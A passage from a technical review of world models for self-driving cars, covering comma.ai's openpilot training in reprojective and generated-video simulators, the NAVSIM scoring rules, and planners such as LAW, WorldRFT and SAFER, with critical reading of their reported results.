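Popov and colleagues also tested recovery by overriding the steering for 0.3 seconds at a time with a 30-degree turn to one side. On a route with two right-angle turns, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance. The world-model policy finished the route despite repeated disturbances. In other examples, it returned to normal driving after being pushed onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic.

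This is the most direct test of their explanation, because the disturbances put the car in the unfamiliar positions that covariate shift produces. But they report only examples, without success rates. Applying two hundred disturbances of varying strength to both policies at the same points would have been far more convincing than one example with a guardrail.

They also trained the system on 450 hours of real driving and ran it in DRIVE Sim, NVIDIA's more realistic simulator. The system coped with an artificial control delay of about a quarter of a second, but they again report no success rates and did not test a cloned policy in DRIVE Sim.

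Only the state estimator, memory and policy run while the car drives, making about ten decisions a second on an in-car computer. The world model does not run then, so any benefit from it must come from what the policy learned during training. Popov and colleagues' results are therefore no evidence that predicting ahead while driving makes a car safer.

### Later comparisons

The closest work to a replication is *X-MOBILITY* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), another NVIDIA project, which trained a warehouse robot to imitate a conventional navigation program. The world-model policy reached its goal in 96% of runs in designed warehouses and 68% of runs among random obstacles, compared with 92% and 56% for a cloned policy with the same image encoder. With 50 runs in each setting, these gaps amount to two and six runs. The cloned policy also had no memory, unlike the one in NVIDIA's driving ablation.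 Resetting the world-model policy's memory at every step cut its success to 72% and 16%.

The training data made the larger difference. The world model first learned from 160,000 frames of a robot moving at random, then from the navigation program. Without the random frames, success fell to 88% and 44%, below plain cloning. This supports the earlier point that a world model can learn from bad driving that a cloned policy should not copy. Liu and colleagues also retrained an adapted MILE, which succeeded in only 34% and 26% of runs, even though its speed predictions were the most accurate on recorded data. They suspect the causes were route information lost during compression and a weaker image encoder.

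Evidence from much larger driving datasets is more favourable to world models but less direct. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two large vision-language models to drive, each with and without the extra task of predicting camera images. With 70 million frames of training data, prediction reduced one model's collision rate by 20% and the average error in its planned path by 29%. For the other model, the reductions were 16% and 4%. With 700,000 frames, prediction led to fewer collisions but a less accurate path in one model, and the reverse in the other.

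The gain at 70 million frames suggests that prediction still helps when there are many recordings to learn from. However, Li and colleagues tested three-second plans open-loop in 100 recorded scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would recover from their own errors.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does include a closed-loop test, which compares a policy built from a driving video generator with Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model about five times as large. In 574 simulated scenes based on real drives, the new policy collided in 4.2% of scenes and Alpamayo in 6.9%. Rear collisions account for most of the gap, and frontal collisions were nearly as common with both models (0.9% against 1.0%). Like NVIDIA's earlier system, the new policy does not generate future video while driving.

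The two policies differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning to predict video. The test protocol also counts collisions only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path, so it can miss crashes after large departures, where a policy that had learned to recover should have its greatest advantage.

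## Training in a generated video simulator: comma.ai's driver assistance system

NVIDIA's ablation did not show whether a world model helps by producing better features or by letting the policy train on the results of its own actions. An experiment at comma.ai, an American company, is more informative about the second explanation, because one of its policies trained this way without any learned dynamics.

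comma.ai sells a camera device that owners attach to ordinary cars. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers and can control the speed while the driver supervises. The company's home page, *make driving chill*, counts more than 30,000 cars with the device. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compared three ways of training its steering policy on human driving: plain behaviour cloning, practice in a simulator that shifts recorded images by geometry, and practice in video generated by a world model.

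### Shifting a recorded image

The geometric method, called reprojective simulation, starts from a recorded drive and calculates what the camera would have captured from a slightly different position. It needs a depth map, an estimate of how far away the surface behind each pixel is. If the camera moves d metres to the right, a point at depth Z moves from horizontal position u in the image to

u′ = u − f × d / Z

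where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a move of half a metre, a vehicle 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and a sign 50 metres away by only 10. If the depth map wrongly puts the vehicle at 8 metres, it shifts by 62.5 pixels and ends up in the wrong place.

In its 2016 test, NVIDIA also warped recorded frames to follow the network's steering. comma.ai uses its simulator for training as well as testing, so the policy steers, receives the shifted images and learns to steer back. According to comma.ai's companion post to the paper (2025), openpilot had used policies trained this way for steering since version 0.8.15.

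The same post lists the method's faults. Moving the camera uncovers surfaces that the original image did not show, and the simulator has to fill them in. It also renders reflections and headlights incorrectly, which is a particular problem at night. To limit such errors, comma.ai usually keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of the recorded one. The method also assumes a static scene, so a neighbouring driver does not react when the simulated car swerves towards them.

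### Generating the next frame

The world model replaces this geometry with two networks. One compresses the camera images into latent states, and the other, a dynamics model, predicts the next latent state from the past ones and the car's position and orientation. In the version described in comma.ai's release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the compressor reduces a pair of images, one wide and one narrow, to 16,384 numbers. To simulate a steering error, the world model generates the next frame as the camera would capture it from, for example, half a metre further left.

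The dynamics model is a diffusion transformer. A transformer is a network in which each part of the input can draw on other parts, here patches of the current and earlier frames. Diffusion means that the network produces a frame by gradually removing noise from random numbers. comma.ai's later notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), name the training method as rectified flow. It mixes a real compressed frame with noise,

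xₛ = (1 − s) × noise + s × frame

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished frame). The network receives xₛ and learns to output the difference, frame − noise. To generate a frame, it starts from noise and takes 15 small steps in the direction it outputs. At the start, the noise contains no information about the frame, so the best possible output points towards an average of all plausible next frames. Later steps settle on one of them.

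Each generated frame then becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small error, such as a slightly blurred lane marking, can grow until the road is unrecognizable. The simulator has its own covariate shift because it learned from clean recordings but has to continue from its own output. Goff and colleagues add noise to past frames during training so the model learns to produce a clean frame from flawed ones.

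### A label that leads back to the human's path

A simulator for imitation learning has to provide the right action as well as the image. Goff and colleagues give the dynamics model an extra output, the plan head, which learns from human drivers' paths to predict the path the car should take. But this brings back the problem the simulator was meant to solve, because human drivers who are half a metre off the lane centre rarely got there by mistake, so a model trained on their recordings is unlikely to predict a return to the centre.

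Comma.ai's solution is future anchoring. Besides the past frames, the world model receives frames from a few moments later in the recording, which show where the human driver ended up. If the simulated car is half a metre too far left and the later frames come from the centre of the lane, the predicted path has to lead back to the centre. The policy being trained has to produce the same path without the later frames, using only the present and past.

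The corrections are small. At 15 metres per second, a car that moves half a metre back to the lane centre over three seconds points an average of 0.6 degrees towards it. A policy can omit this correction and still closely match most recordings.

The world model thus does the job of the expert in DAgger, labelling the situations the learner gets into, and nobody has to write a reward function. But it shares a weakness with the privileged experts in CARLA, because it has information the learner lacks. In one example from comma.ai's companion post, the later frames show the car past a junction, so the model turns the traffic light green to let it through. If the planned path speeds up before the light changes, the policy has no way to learn why.

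Anchoring probably also limits what the policy can learn about danger. The later frames come from a drive that continued normally, so every rollout has to end in a scene where nothing went wrong. If the policy swerves in a way that would have caused a pile-up, the simulator cannot generate a consistent path from the swerve to that scene. This matters little for staying in lane but could matter a great deal for emergency braking.

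### Seven hundred bits per frame

Policies can also learn to steer by the simulator's flaws instead of the road. In reprojective simulation, images are undistorted on the recorded path and become more distorted farther from it, so a policy can return to the path by measuring the distortion. On a real road no image is distorted, so such a policy behaves as if it were always on course and never corrects its errors. comma.ai calls this cheating, and it is another case of causal confusion.

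The remedy is to limit how much information the policy receives. comma.ai introduced the current limit in *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022). An image network reduces each frame to n feature values, and training adds random noise to them. Information theory gives the most that can then get through:

capacity = (n / 2) × log₂(1 + SNR)

where SNR is the strength of the features relative to the noise. comma.ai set it so that the capacity was about 700 bits per frame. With 512 features, for example, the signal would be 5.7 times as strong as the noise. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes 786,432 bits, over a thousand times as much.

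With so little room, the network has to keep what helps it predict driving and drop most of the rest. The noise sets a hard limit on the information. An earlier version used a penalty that limited it only on average, so a single frame could exceed the limit, and the penalty's weight needed careful tuning. But along with simulator artefacts, a hard limit can remove a faint but important detail, such as a pedestrian far down the road, if that detail seldom affects the recorded driving.

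### Three policies, one clear loser

Goff and colleagues tested whether each policy could bring the car to the centre of its lane and whether it could complete a lane change. They also measured each policy's error on recorded drives:

| Training | Lane centring | Lane changes | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice in reprojective simulation | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
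| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy failed most of the tests. If it were as good at lane centring as the others, and the runs were independent, a gap of 5 passes against 24 would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times. On-policy training explains the better results, as it did for the kart that learned with DAgger.

The learned dynamics did not improve the test results. The policy trained in the geometric simulator passed all 44 tests, and the one trained in the world model passed 43. The tests were too easy to separate the two, since a policy that fails 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 24 lane-centring runs. They do show that a car can learn to correct its steering without a learned model of the world, because geometry is enough to calculate how the camera's view changes when the car moves half a metre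 to the left.

The cloned policy was also a weak baseline, because it was trained without the shifted views or artificial mistakes used for NVIDIA's 2016 system and ChauffeurNet. A comparison with a policy cloned from such data would have shown whether training in a simulator is necessary or examples of how to recover are enough.

### Better predictions, worse driving

The cloned policy had the lowest open-loop error of the three policies but drove by far the worst. The policy trained in the world model had the highest error, 9% above the cloned policy's, but passed 43 tests, while the cloned policy passed 13. Choosing between these two by their error on recordings alone would have favoured the cloned policy, which could not stay in its lane.

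A likely reason is that the two kinds of training teach different responses to being off centre. Suppose the car is 20 centimetres left of the lane centre. In a recording, the human driver is usually content to be there and drives straight on. In a simulator that pushes the car around, the car is often there because it was pushed, and the training label is a path back to the centre. If half of these cases in training came from pushes, a policy that minimises squared error would plan to return halfway. On a recording where the human drove straight on, its path would end 10 centimetres from the human's and count as an error. The cloned policy would predict the straight path perfectly, but if a real gust of wind pushed the car 20 centimetres off centre, it would stay there until the next gust moved it further.

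Open-loop error was just as misleading in the GTA V experiment, but those policies differed in their inputs, while these differed in their training method. Together with Waymo's scaling study, this result suggests that open-loop error is a reasonable guide to whether a larger network has learned more from the same kind of training. It is a poor guide to whether one kind of training produces a better driver than another, which is what a comparison of world models with cloning has to establish.

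### What geometry cannot supply

Goff and colleagues base their case for the world model on the limits of reprojection rather than on these scores. The main limits are its short range and its inability to show how other road users react. comma.ai also expects the learned simulator to improve with more data and computing power, whereas someone has to program each improvement to a geometric simulator.

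These are good reasons to expect an advantage in merging, overtaking or dense traffic, but lane centring and lane changes alone do not test for it. The test covered only steering, and small steering corrections rarely take a car 4 metres from the recorded path. Speed errors do so quickly, since a car driving 2 metres per second slower than the recorded one is 4 metres behind it after two seconds.

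Future anchoring may weaken the argument about other road users, because the later frames show where the neighbouring cars ended up in the recording. A neighbouring car can brake or swerve in the generated video, but it has to be back in its recorded place by the end. It can therefore react briefly, but if it stayed in front in the recording, it can't give way in a merge and stay behind.

### Five hundred users

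comma.ai could also test its policies on real cars, which most of the research groups in this field can't do. Goff and colleagues collected data from 500 users of openpilot. With the policy trained in reprojective simulation, users made 47,047 trips and had the system engaged for 48.10% of the distance. With the policy trained in the world model, they made 40,026 trips and had it engaged for 52.49%.

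These figures show that a policy trained in generated video can steer real cars in everyday traffic, which none of the CARLA results show. They are weaker evidence about which simulator is better. The comparison is less precise than the number of trips suggests, because trips by the same person are alike and one commuter can contribute hundreds.

The share of distance driven with the system engaged also depends on the kind of road. Suppose people engage it for 80% of their motorway distance and 20% of the rest. If motorways make up 47% of the total distance, the overall share is about 48%. A few holiday weekends could raise the motorway portion to 54%, which would raise the overall share to about 52% with no change in the policy.

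Engagement measures whether drivers were willing to leave the system on. It rises when the steering is smoother, and it may also rise when drivers become too trusting. It does not count near misses. Goff and colleagues did not give users the cloned policy, and its lane-centring results would have given them little reason to do so. The field data therefore contain no comparison between a world model and behaviour cloning.

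### From steering to speed

Later releases made openpilot rely more on the world model, in two steps. In version 0.10, from August 2025, the world model began supplying the training labels, while the images still came from reprojection. Until then, a hand-tuned planner had calculated how to return the simulated car to the human's path, and engineers had to adjust how aggressively it did so. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the policy now learns a path that begins at the car's current position, and the hand-tuned planner is no longer used for steering.

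During training, comma.ai disturbs the simulated car with errors such as steering lag. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes a change that makes every rollout begin without any disturbance. Training in the world model requires this because the world model has to continue from real frames, which show the car where the human drove it. The geometric simulator, by contrast, could start with the car already off course.

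Version 0.11 of openpilot was the first release trained on both generated images and generated labels. *comma.ai openpilot*, an independent set of technical notes, dates it to 17 March 2026. The release's world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or almost five years. Each training example contains two seconds of past video, up to seven seconds to simulate and one second of the future as an anchor. The image network still learns from recordings, and only the small transformer that chooses actions learns by practising in the simulator.

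The most interesting change is to speed control, for which openpilot has two modes. Chill mode keeps a set speed and follows the car ahead using conventional rules. In Experimental mode, introduced in 2022, the network controls the speed, including slowing for bends and stopping at traffic lights. Policies for Experimental mode had been trained in the geometric simulator, which could show only small differences in speed. According to *openpilot 0.11*, they therefore had little training in speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed, and they did not reliably drive at one on the motorway.

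comma.ai tested the new policy by starting it at various speeds on an empty motorway, including from a standstill, and found it "much more confident" than earlier versions at reaching an appropriate speed. Among users of the development version, Experimental mode became more popular than the conventional cruise control. This is the best evidence so far that generated video taught the policy something geometry could not, and it is what the 4-metre limit would lead one to expect. But the new release also had a larger world model than the last one, and comma.ai did not train a matching policy in the old simulator. The popularity of a mode is again a measure of what drivers like.

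comma.ai makes a bolder argument about cheating: a policy smaller than its simulator will not exploit it. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* controller is a counterexample, since it was far smaller than the model it trained in and still found ways to make fireballs vanish. That controller was searching for a high score, whereas comma.ai's policy copies a path and gains nothing from making an obstacle disappear. But the cheating in the geometric simulator also came from copying. Whether the policy has learned some subtler flaw of the generated video can only be found out on real images.

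The learned simulator also takes a lot of compute to run. One GPU generates 12.2 frames per second, which at the video's five frames per second is 2.4 hours of driving per hour. That is enough for imitation, where every frame comes with a label. Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million samples for reinforcement learning in CARLA, and their whole training run took 56 GPU-days. Generating 300 million frames with the learned simulator would take a single GPU 285 days.

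### Crashes into stopped vehicles

In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes a car with openpilot hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. The regulator's early view is that the software "may not have adequately detected or responded to" these vehicles.

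The crashes are not evidence against training in a world model. One of the fatal crashes happened in February 2026, before version 0.11 came out, and comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. In version 0.10, Chill mode still used conventional rules to follow the car ahead. comma.ai had worked on this weakness in that release. It had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames when training the network to detect the car ahead, and it cut that share to 52%. It then checked the result in 25 CARLA scenes with a stopped car.

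Engagement is a poor substitute for a safety record. A driver may leave the system on for hundreds of uneventful hours, all of which count in its favour, before it meets a stationary vehicle on a motorway. A policy could also pass all 44 of Goff and colleagues' tests without having to brake.

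## Predicting future features as an aid to imitation: LAW, WorldRFT and the NAVSIM scores

comma.ai's world model has to produce convincing video, because the policy practises on its images. LAW, the earlier example of prediction as an extra training signal, forecasts only image features. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, trained it with and without its predictor on three benchmarks.

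### A second loss beside imitation

At each moment, LAW's encoder turns the camera images into L feature vectors. A planning network uses them to output a path, w, made up of M future positions. The predictor takes the features and the planned path and forecasts the feature vectors of the next frame, v̂. The recording contains that frame, so the encoder can process it too and supply the correct vectors, v. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

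forecast loss = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖²

path loss = (1/M) Σⱼ |wⱼ − w*ⱼ|

where w* is the expert's path. The path loss is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Training can reduce the forecast loss by changing the encoder or the planner. The encoder can keep information that helps predict the next frame, such as how fast the gap to the car in front is closing. The planner can correct its path. Suppose the human turned left but the network plans to go straight on. The predictor forecasts the features of the road ahead, but the next frame shows the side street, so moving the path towards the left turn reduces the error. As in Dreamer, the encoder could also make forecasting easier by leaving out important information, but here the path loss discourages this.

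LAW does not learn the consequences of a bad plan, because its predictor receives the network's own plan while the next frame always shows the result of what the human did. Unlike the policy in NVIDIA's ablation, LAW's policy is also not trained away from the human's course. Any benefit must come from better features or from the additional training to match the human's path.

### With and without the predictor

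| Test | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, displacement error | 0.71 m | 0.61 m |
| nuScenes, collision rate | 0.41% | 0.30% |
| nuScenes with labels, displacement error | 0.54 m | 0.49 m |
| nuScenes with labels, collision rate | 0.25% | 0.19% |
| NAVSIM, PDMS | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| CARLA, driving score | 67.9 ± 2.1 | 70.1 ± 2.6 |

The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. Displacement error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's over the next three seconds. In the rows marked "with labels", the network also learned from labelled maps and the paths of other vehicles.

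Most of the gain on nuScenes depended on giving the predictor the planned path. Without it, the error fell only to 0.68 metres. Forecasting 1.5 seconds ahead worked best, reducing the error to 0.58 metres. Forecasting ten seconds ahead gave no benefit.

The CARLA routes are the only closed-loop test of the three, and the gain there is the least convincing because the 2.2-point difference is about as large as the spread in either system's results.

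Another reason the nuScenes figures are weak evidence is that a planner can easily do well on nuScenes, as described in *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. Zhai and co-authors showed in 2023 that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, could match the best displacement errors of the time. Li and co-authors reported the same weakness that year and found that about 75% of the scenes involve simple straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly the right answer. Many planners also receive a direction command taken from the end of the human driver's path, which reveals part of the answer.

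LAW did not use the car's past motion on nuScenes, so its improvement does not come from that shortcut. But a plan that ends 10 centimetres closer to the human's on a straight road is weak evidence that the car would avoid a crash.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM also uses real recordings, but it excludes easy scenes, defined as those in which a car that held its speed and heading would score above 0.8. It also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, since these often had faulty labels. About 12,000 test scenes remain. On these, a network that receives only the car's own motion and a direction command scored 65.6, while the first camera-based networks scored about 84.

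In each scene, the policy outputs one path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
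- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with exact positions estimates it could cover safely.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car at any point comes within a set time of a collision, assuming constant speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or jerks beyond set limits and 1 otherwise.

In the earlier braking example, suppose the car can safely travel at most 40 metres in the four seconds and the comfort limit lies between the two braking strengths. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 36 metres, so EP is 0.9 and the score is (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels less than 19 metres and fails the comfort check, so the score is (2.3 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.61. If it holds its speed, it collides and scores 0.

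The benchmark scores each scene and then averages the results. Multiplying a system's average subscores therefore does not give its total, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out. A policy that collides in half of the scenes and leaves the road in the other half averages 50% on both subscores, but its PDMS is zero.

Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, and they lose almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they average 87.5%. They have perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance because the designers removed scenes where the human scored below 80. Failing any of these checks would have put the human below that threshold. A policy can therefore match the human score by making more progress, even if it sometimes crashes.

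Because the policy plans only once, small errors cannot build up. The other road users do not react to the car. PDMS does not count collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, or check whether the car obeys traffic lights and stop signs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes NAVSIM's first version as "open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics", which is more accurate than calling NAVSIM a closed-loop test, as many papers do.

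PDMS still predicts closed-loop driving much better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Displacement error showed no significant correlation with the driving score. But a lead of a few PDMS points does not always carry over to Bench2Drive. SafeDrive scored higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM (91.6 against 88.6) but lower on Bench2Drive (66.8 against 73.9).

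LAW's gain of 7.1 points on NAVSIM is too large to be chance, since three training runs of the same TransFuser network differed by only about a point. But the gain was measured against a weak planner, a version of LAW without prediction that learned only from the human's path. TransFuser also learned to detect objects and draw a labelled map. Its camera-only version scored 83.8 with those labels, and LAW scored 84.6 without them. Predicting features therefore helped the planner about as much as labels did in this experiment, which is useful because people have to produce the labels.

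### What the reward added in WorldRFT

*WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from LAW's training method and changes both the encoder and the planner. The encoder receives three-dimensional geometry from a frozen network, VGGT, and labels for regions of the image from another existing model. The planner estimates a target area, a path with a point every 2 metres and a trajectory with a point every half second, then refines all three using image features from around the planned positions.

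The second change was a round of reinforcement learning. The policy treats its planned trajectory as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and samples a group of trajectories from it. Each point on a trajectory gets a reward of −1 if the car would overlap another road user there, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares the trajectories within the group:

relative reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

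If one of four trajectories collides at a given point, its relative reward there is −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. Each point's credit also includes the relative rewards of all later points, because an early swerve changes where the car ends up. If none of the samples collides, all rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing about collisions from that scene. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned version.

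The collision check uses the outlines of surrounding vehicles, not predicted features, so prediction serves only as an extra training signal, as in LAW.

| System | Displacement error | Collision rate | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | 0.61 m | 0.30% | 84.6 |
| WorldRFT before the reward stage | 0.47 m | 0.15% | 87.0 |
| WorldRFT | 0.48 m | 0.05% | 87.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.08% | 88.1 |

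The reward slightly increased the displacement error, so it did not make the plans more like the human's. The reward accounts for 0.8 of the 3.2 points gained on NAVSIM and for 0.10 of the 0.25 percentage points by which the collision rate fell. The nuScenes test set has about 6,000 frames, so 0.10 percentage points is roughly six frames. *EponaX* (2026) reports a similar gain on NAVSIM for another planner with a world model, whose score rose from 91.9 to 92.5 after reinforcement learning.

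The rest of the improvement over LAW came before the reward stage, but it is not evidence for the world model either, because LAW already predicted the next frame's features in the same way. WorldRFT differs from LAW in its geometry network, extra labels and planner. Without the geometry network, the two extra planning tasks and the refinement, WorldRFT's displacement error was 0.59 metres even with the reward, almost the same as LAW's. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without feature prediction, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

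A version that also receives the car's own motion had a displacement error of 0.33 metres on nuScenes, down from 0.48 without that input. This is a larger drop than LAW achieved by adding its predictor.

DiffusionDrive, trained by imitation alone, reached a PDMS 0.3 points higher than WorldRFT's. It starts from a set of typical paths with noise added and removes the noise in a few steps, which lets it propose several different manoeuvres quickly. It uses lidar as well as cameras, but that probably explains little of its score, since lidar raised TransFuser's score by only 0.2 points. Two training runs of the same network can differ by more than the gap between DiffusionDrive and WorldRFT, so the gap does not favour either method.

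### Features from a video generator and from several frames ahead

*DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a planner the internal features of a video generator, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to continue driving videos. The planner is 15 times smaller and learns by imitation. It produces a path using features from each of the generator's layers, taken as the generator begins to turn noise into future frames.

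DriveLaW scored 89.1 PDMS. It scored 85.9 when its video generator had been trained on general video but no driving video, and the score rose steadily as driving video was added, up to 7.6 million samples. Some of this video came from nuPlan, which also supplies NAVSIM's scenes, so part of the gain may come from training on the same cities.

One experiment varied when the planner takes the generator's features. The score was 89.1 after the first step of noise removal, 86.9 after the fifth and 23.2 after the tenth, so the planner did worse as the picture of the future neared completion. Xia and colleagues suggest that later features contain visual detail that gets in the way of planning. The planner seems to benefit from what the generator learned about driving scenes while training to make forecasts, rather than from a finished forecast.

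*Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses its predictor only during training. An encoder compresses each camera image into 16 vectors, and the predictor learns to forecast these vectors for several later frames, along with the car's speed, acceleration and direction command. The target vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which makes them steadier than LAW's. When the car drives, the planner works directly from the current vectors, and the whole system takes about a tenth of a second per plan.

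Latent-WAM scored 89.3 on EPDMS, the extended version of PDMS. Without the predictor it scored 88.6, so prediction added 0.7 points. Learning geometry from another network added 1.0. In HUGSIM, where the policy does control the car, Latent-WAM completed more of the route than UniAD (45.9% against 40.6%), but both scored 28.9 overall. Wang and colleagues did not report a HUGSIM result without the predictor.

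### The leading scores in 2026

Scores on NAVSIM have risen well above those of WorldRFT and DiffusionDrive. Among the planners with learned prediction, *ReDrive* (2026) reports 91.0 and *SimWAM* (2026) 91.9. Neither generates the future while driving, yet SimWAM beat DriveLaW by 2.8 points. FastWorld, described in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), scored 92.2 and produces 132 plans a second on one graphics card. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports the highest score in this group, 93.8.

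PlanWAM builds on DrivoR, the planner that rates many candidate paths, and scored 0.7 points higher. Latent-WAM gained the same amount from its predictor on the extended score, and LAW gained ten times as much. Feature prediction seems to add much less when the planner is already strong.

Other planners have gone further without it. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists these results:

| Driver | Training | NC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
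|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR-Scale | human demonstrations | 99.1 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| DriveZero | no human demonstrations | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Human | – | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DriveZero matches the human score because it makes more progress. An NC of 99.0 means it caused a collision in 1% to 2% of the scenes, or at least 120 of them.

Planners can also score higher by learning the scoring rule. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, extended TransFuser with a network that estimates the subscores of many candidate paths. Without a world model, it scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, more than 7 points above TransFuser. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found that two planners with exact knowledge of the scene, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, scored only 87.9 and 87.5. Several camera-based planners now score higher, so a high PDMS partly reflects how well a planner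 fits the scoring rule.

### A second plan from a different position

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version of NAVSIM to test what happens after the first plan. Its score is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against the traffic, and TLC penalises running red lights. LK rewards keeping to the lane, while HC and EC are stricter comfort checks. The score ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene, such as crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. Other vehicles now follow simple rules for keeping their distance, so they can brake for the car being tested.

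The more important change is a second stage, in which the policy plans again from several positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. Cao and colleagues reconstructed each scene in three dimensions to render camera images from these positions, which lie up to 2 metres to either side and 5 metres apart along the road. The benchmark scores each new plan, giving the most weight to positions close to the end of the policy's first plan, and multiplies the weighted result by the first plan's score.

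In tests on 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. The two-stage score is still an approximation, because the policy never drives continuously.

The second stage also directly measures covariate shift. The camera-only TransFuser scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, so rendering alone had little effect on the score. On images rendered from the new positions, it scored 44.2. It recognised roads and vehicles about equally well in both sets of rendered images, which suggests that the drop came from poor planning at unfamiliar positions rather than poor perception.

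Many papers, including *Latent-WAM* with its score of 89.3, report EPDMS without this second stage, on the 12,000 ordinary test scenes. Cao and colleagues advise against this because small differences in the calculation change the score. For example, *PlanWAM* reports the human reference score as 90.3, while *EponaX* reports it as 97.9. PlanWAM's own score of 90.9 is slightly above the first human score but well below the second.

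Scores are far lower on navhard, the official two-stage test. In March 2026 the best score was 56.6, from a rule-based planner given exact positions, and DrivoR scored 54.5. *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026) describes a planner that learned from a search through a world model's predictions and uses a single camera view. It scored 91.0 PDMS on the original test but only 39.0 on navhard. Its navhard score is 11.5 points higher than DiffusionDrive's and 15.5 lower than DrivoR's, although the three planners differ in much more than their use of prediction.

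Apart from LAW's inconclusive runs in CARLA, the ablations of LAW, DriveLaW and Latent-WAM used tests in which the car starts where the human driver was. Researchers could test whether predicting features also helps a policy recover from an unfamiliar position by training one of these planners with and without its predictor and comparing the two versions on navhard.

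## Choosing actions by imagining their results: the SAFER planner

The driving systems described so far use their world models mainly during training. On the road, their policies respond to the current state without comparing possible futures. SAFER, which Qu and colleagues published in November 2026, compares 270 imagined futures before every action. It also contains a behaviour-cloned policy that can drive without the planner, which makes it possible to measure the planner's effect on driving.

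In CARLA, SAFER drives from privileged input instead of camera images. The input is a top-down drawing of an area 38 metres square that reaches about 30 metres ahead of the car. It shows the road, the planned route, the traffic lights and the exact positions of vehicles and pedestrians at four moments over the last 1.5 seconds. The results therefore concern how well SAFER chooses actions when it is given exact information about the car's surroundings.

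### One decision in a tenth of a second

An encoder compresses each drawing, together with the car's speed and last command, into a latent state of 256 numbers. The cloned policy uses the last 16 states, which cover 1.6 seconds, to propose the next 16 actions, each made up of one acceleration command and one steering command.

The planner adds six slightly altered copies of this proposal and 128 random variations on its own previous plan, for a total of 135 candidates. The world model then predicts all 16 future states of a candidate in one pass, whereas Dreamer feeds each predicted state back in to get the next. A graphics card can therefore process the whole sequence at once, which makes it practical to test many candidates. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design for robots.

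Each candidate gets a score:

score = Σₖ γᵏ Sₖ rₖ + γ¹⁶ S₁₆ V − 50 × ρ

Here rₖ is the predicted reward at step k, mostly for driving at the right speed along the route, and Sₖ is the probability that the drive has not ended by then. V estimates the value of everything after the last predicted state, and γ is 0.985. The penalty ρ is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the 16 steps. A collision predicted with certainty at the fourth step counts in 13 of the 16 steps and lowers the score by about 41 points, while one at the last step lowers it by only 3.

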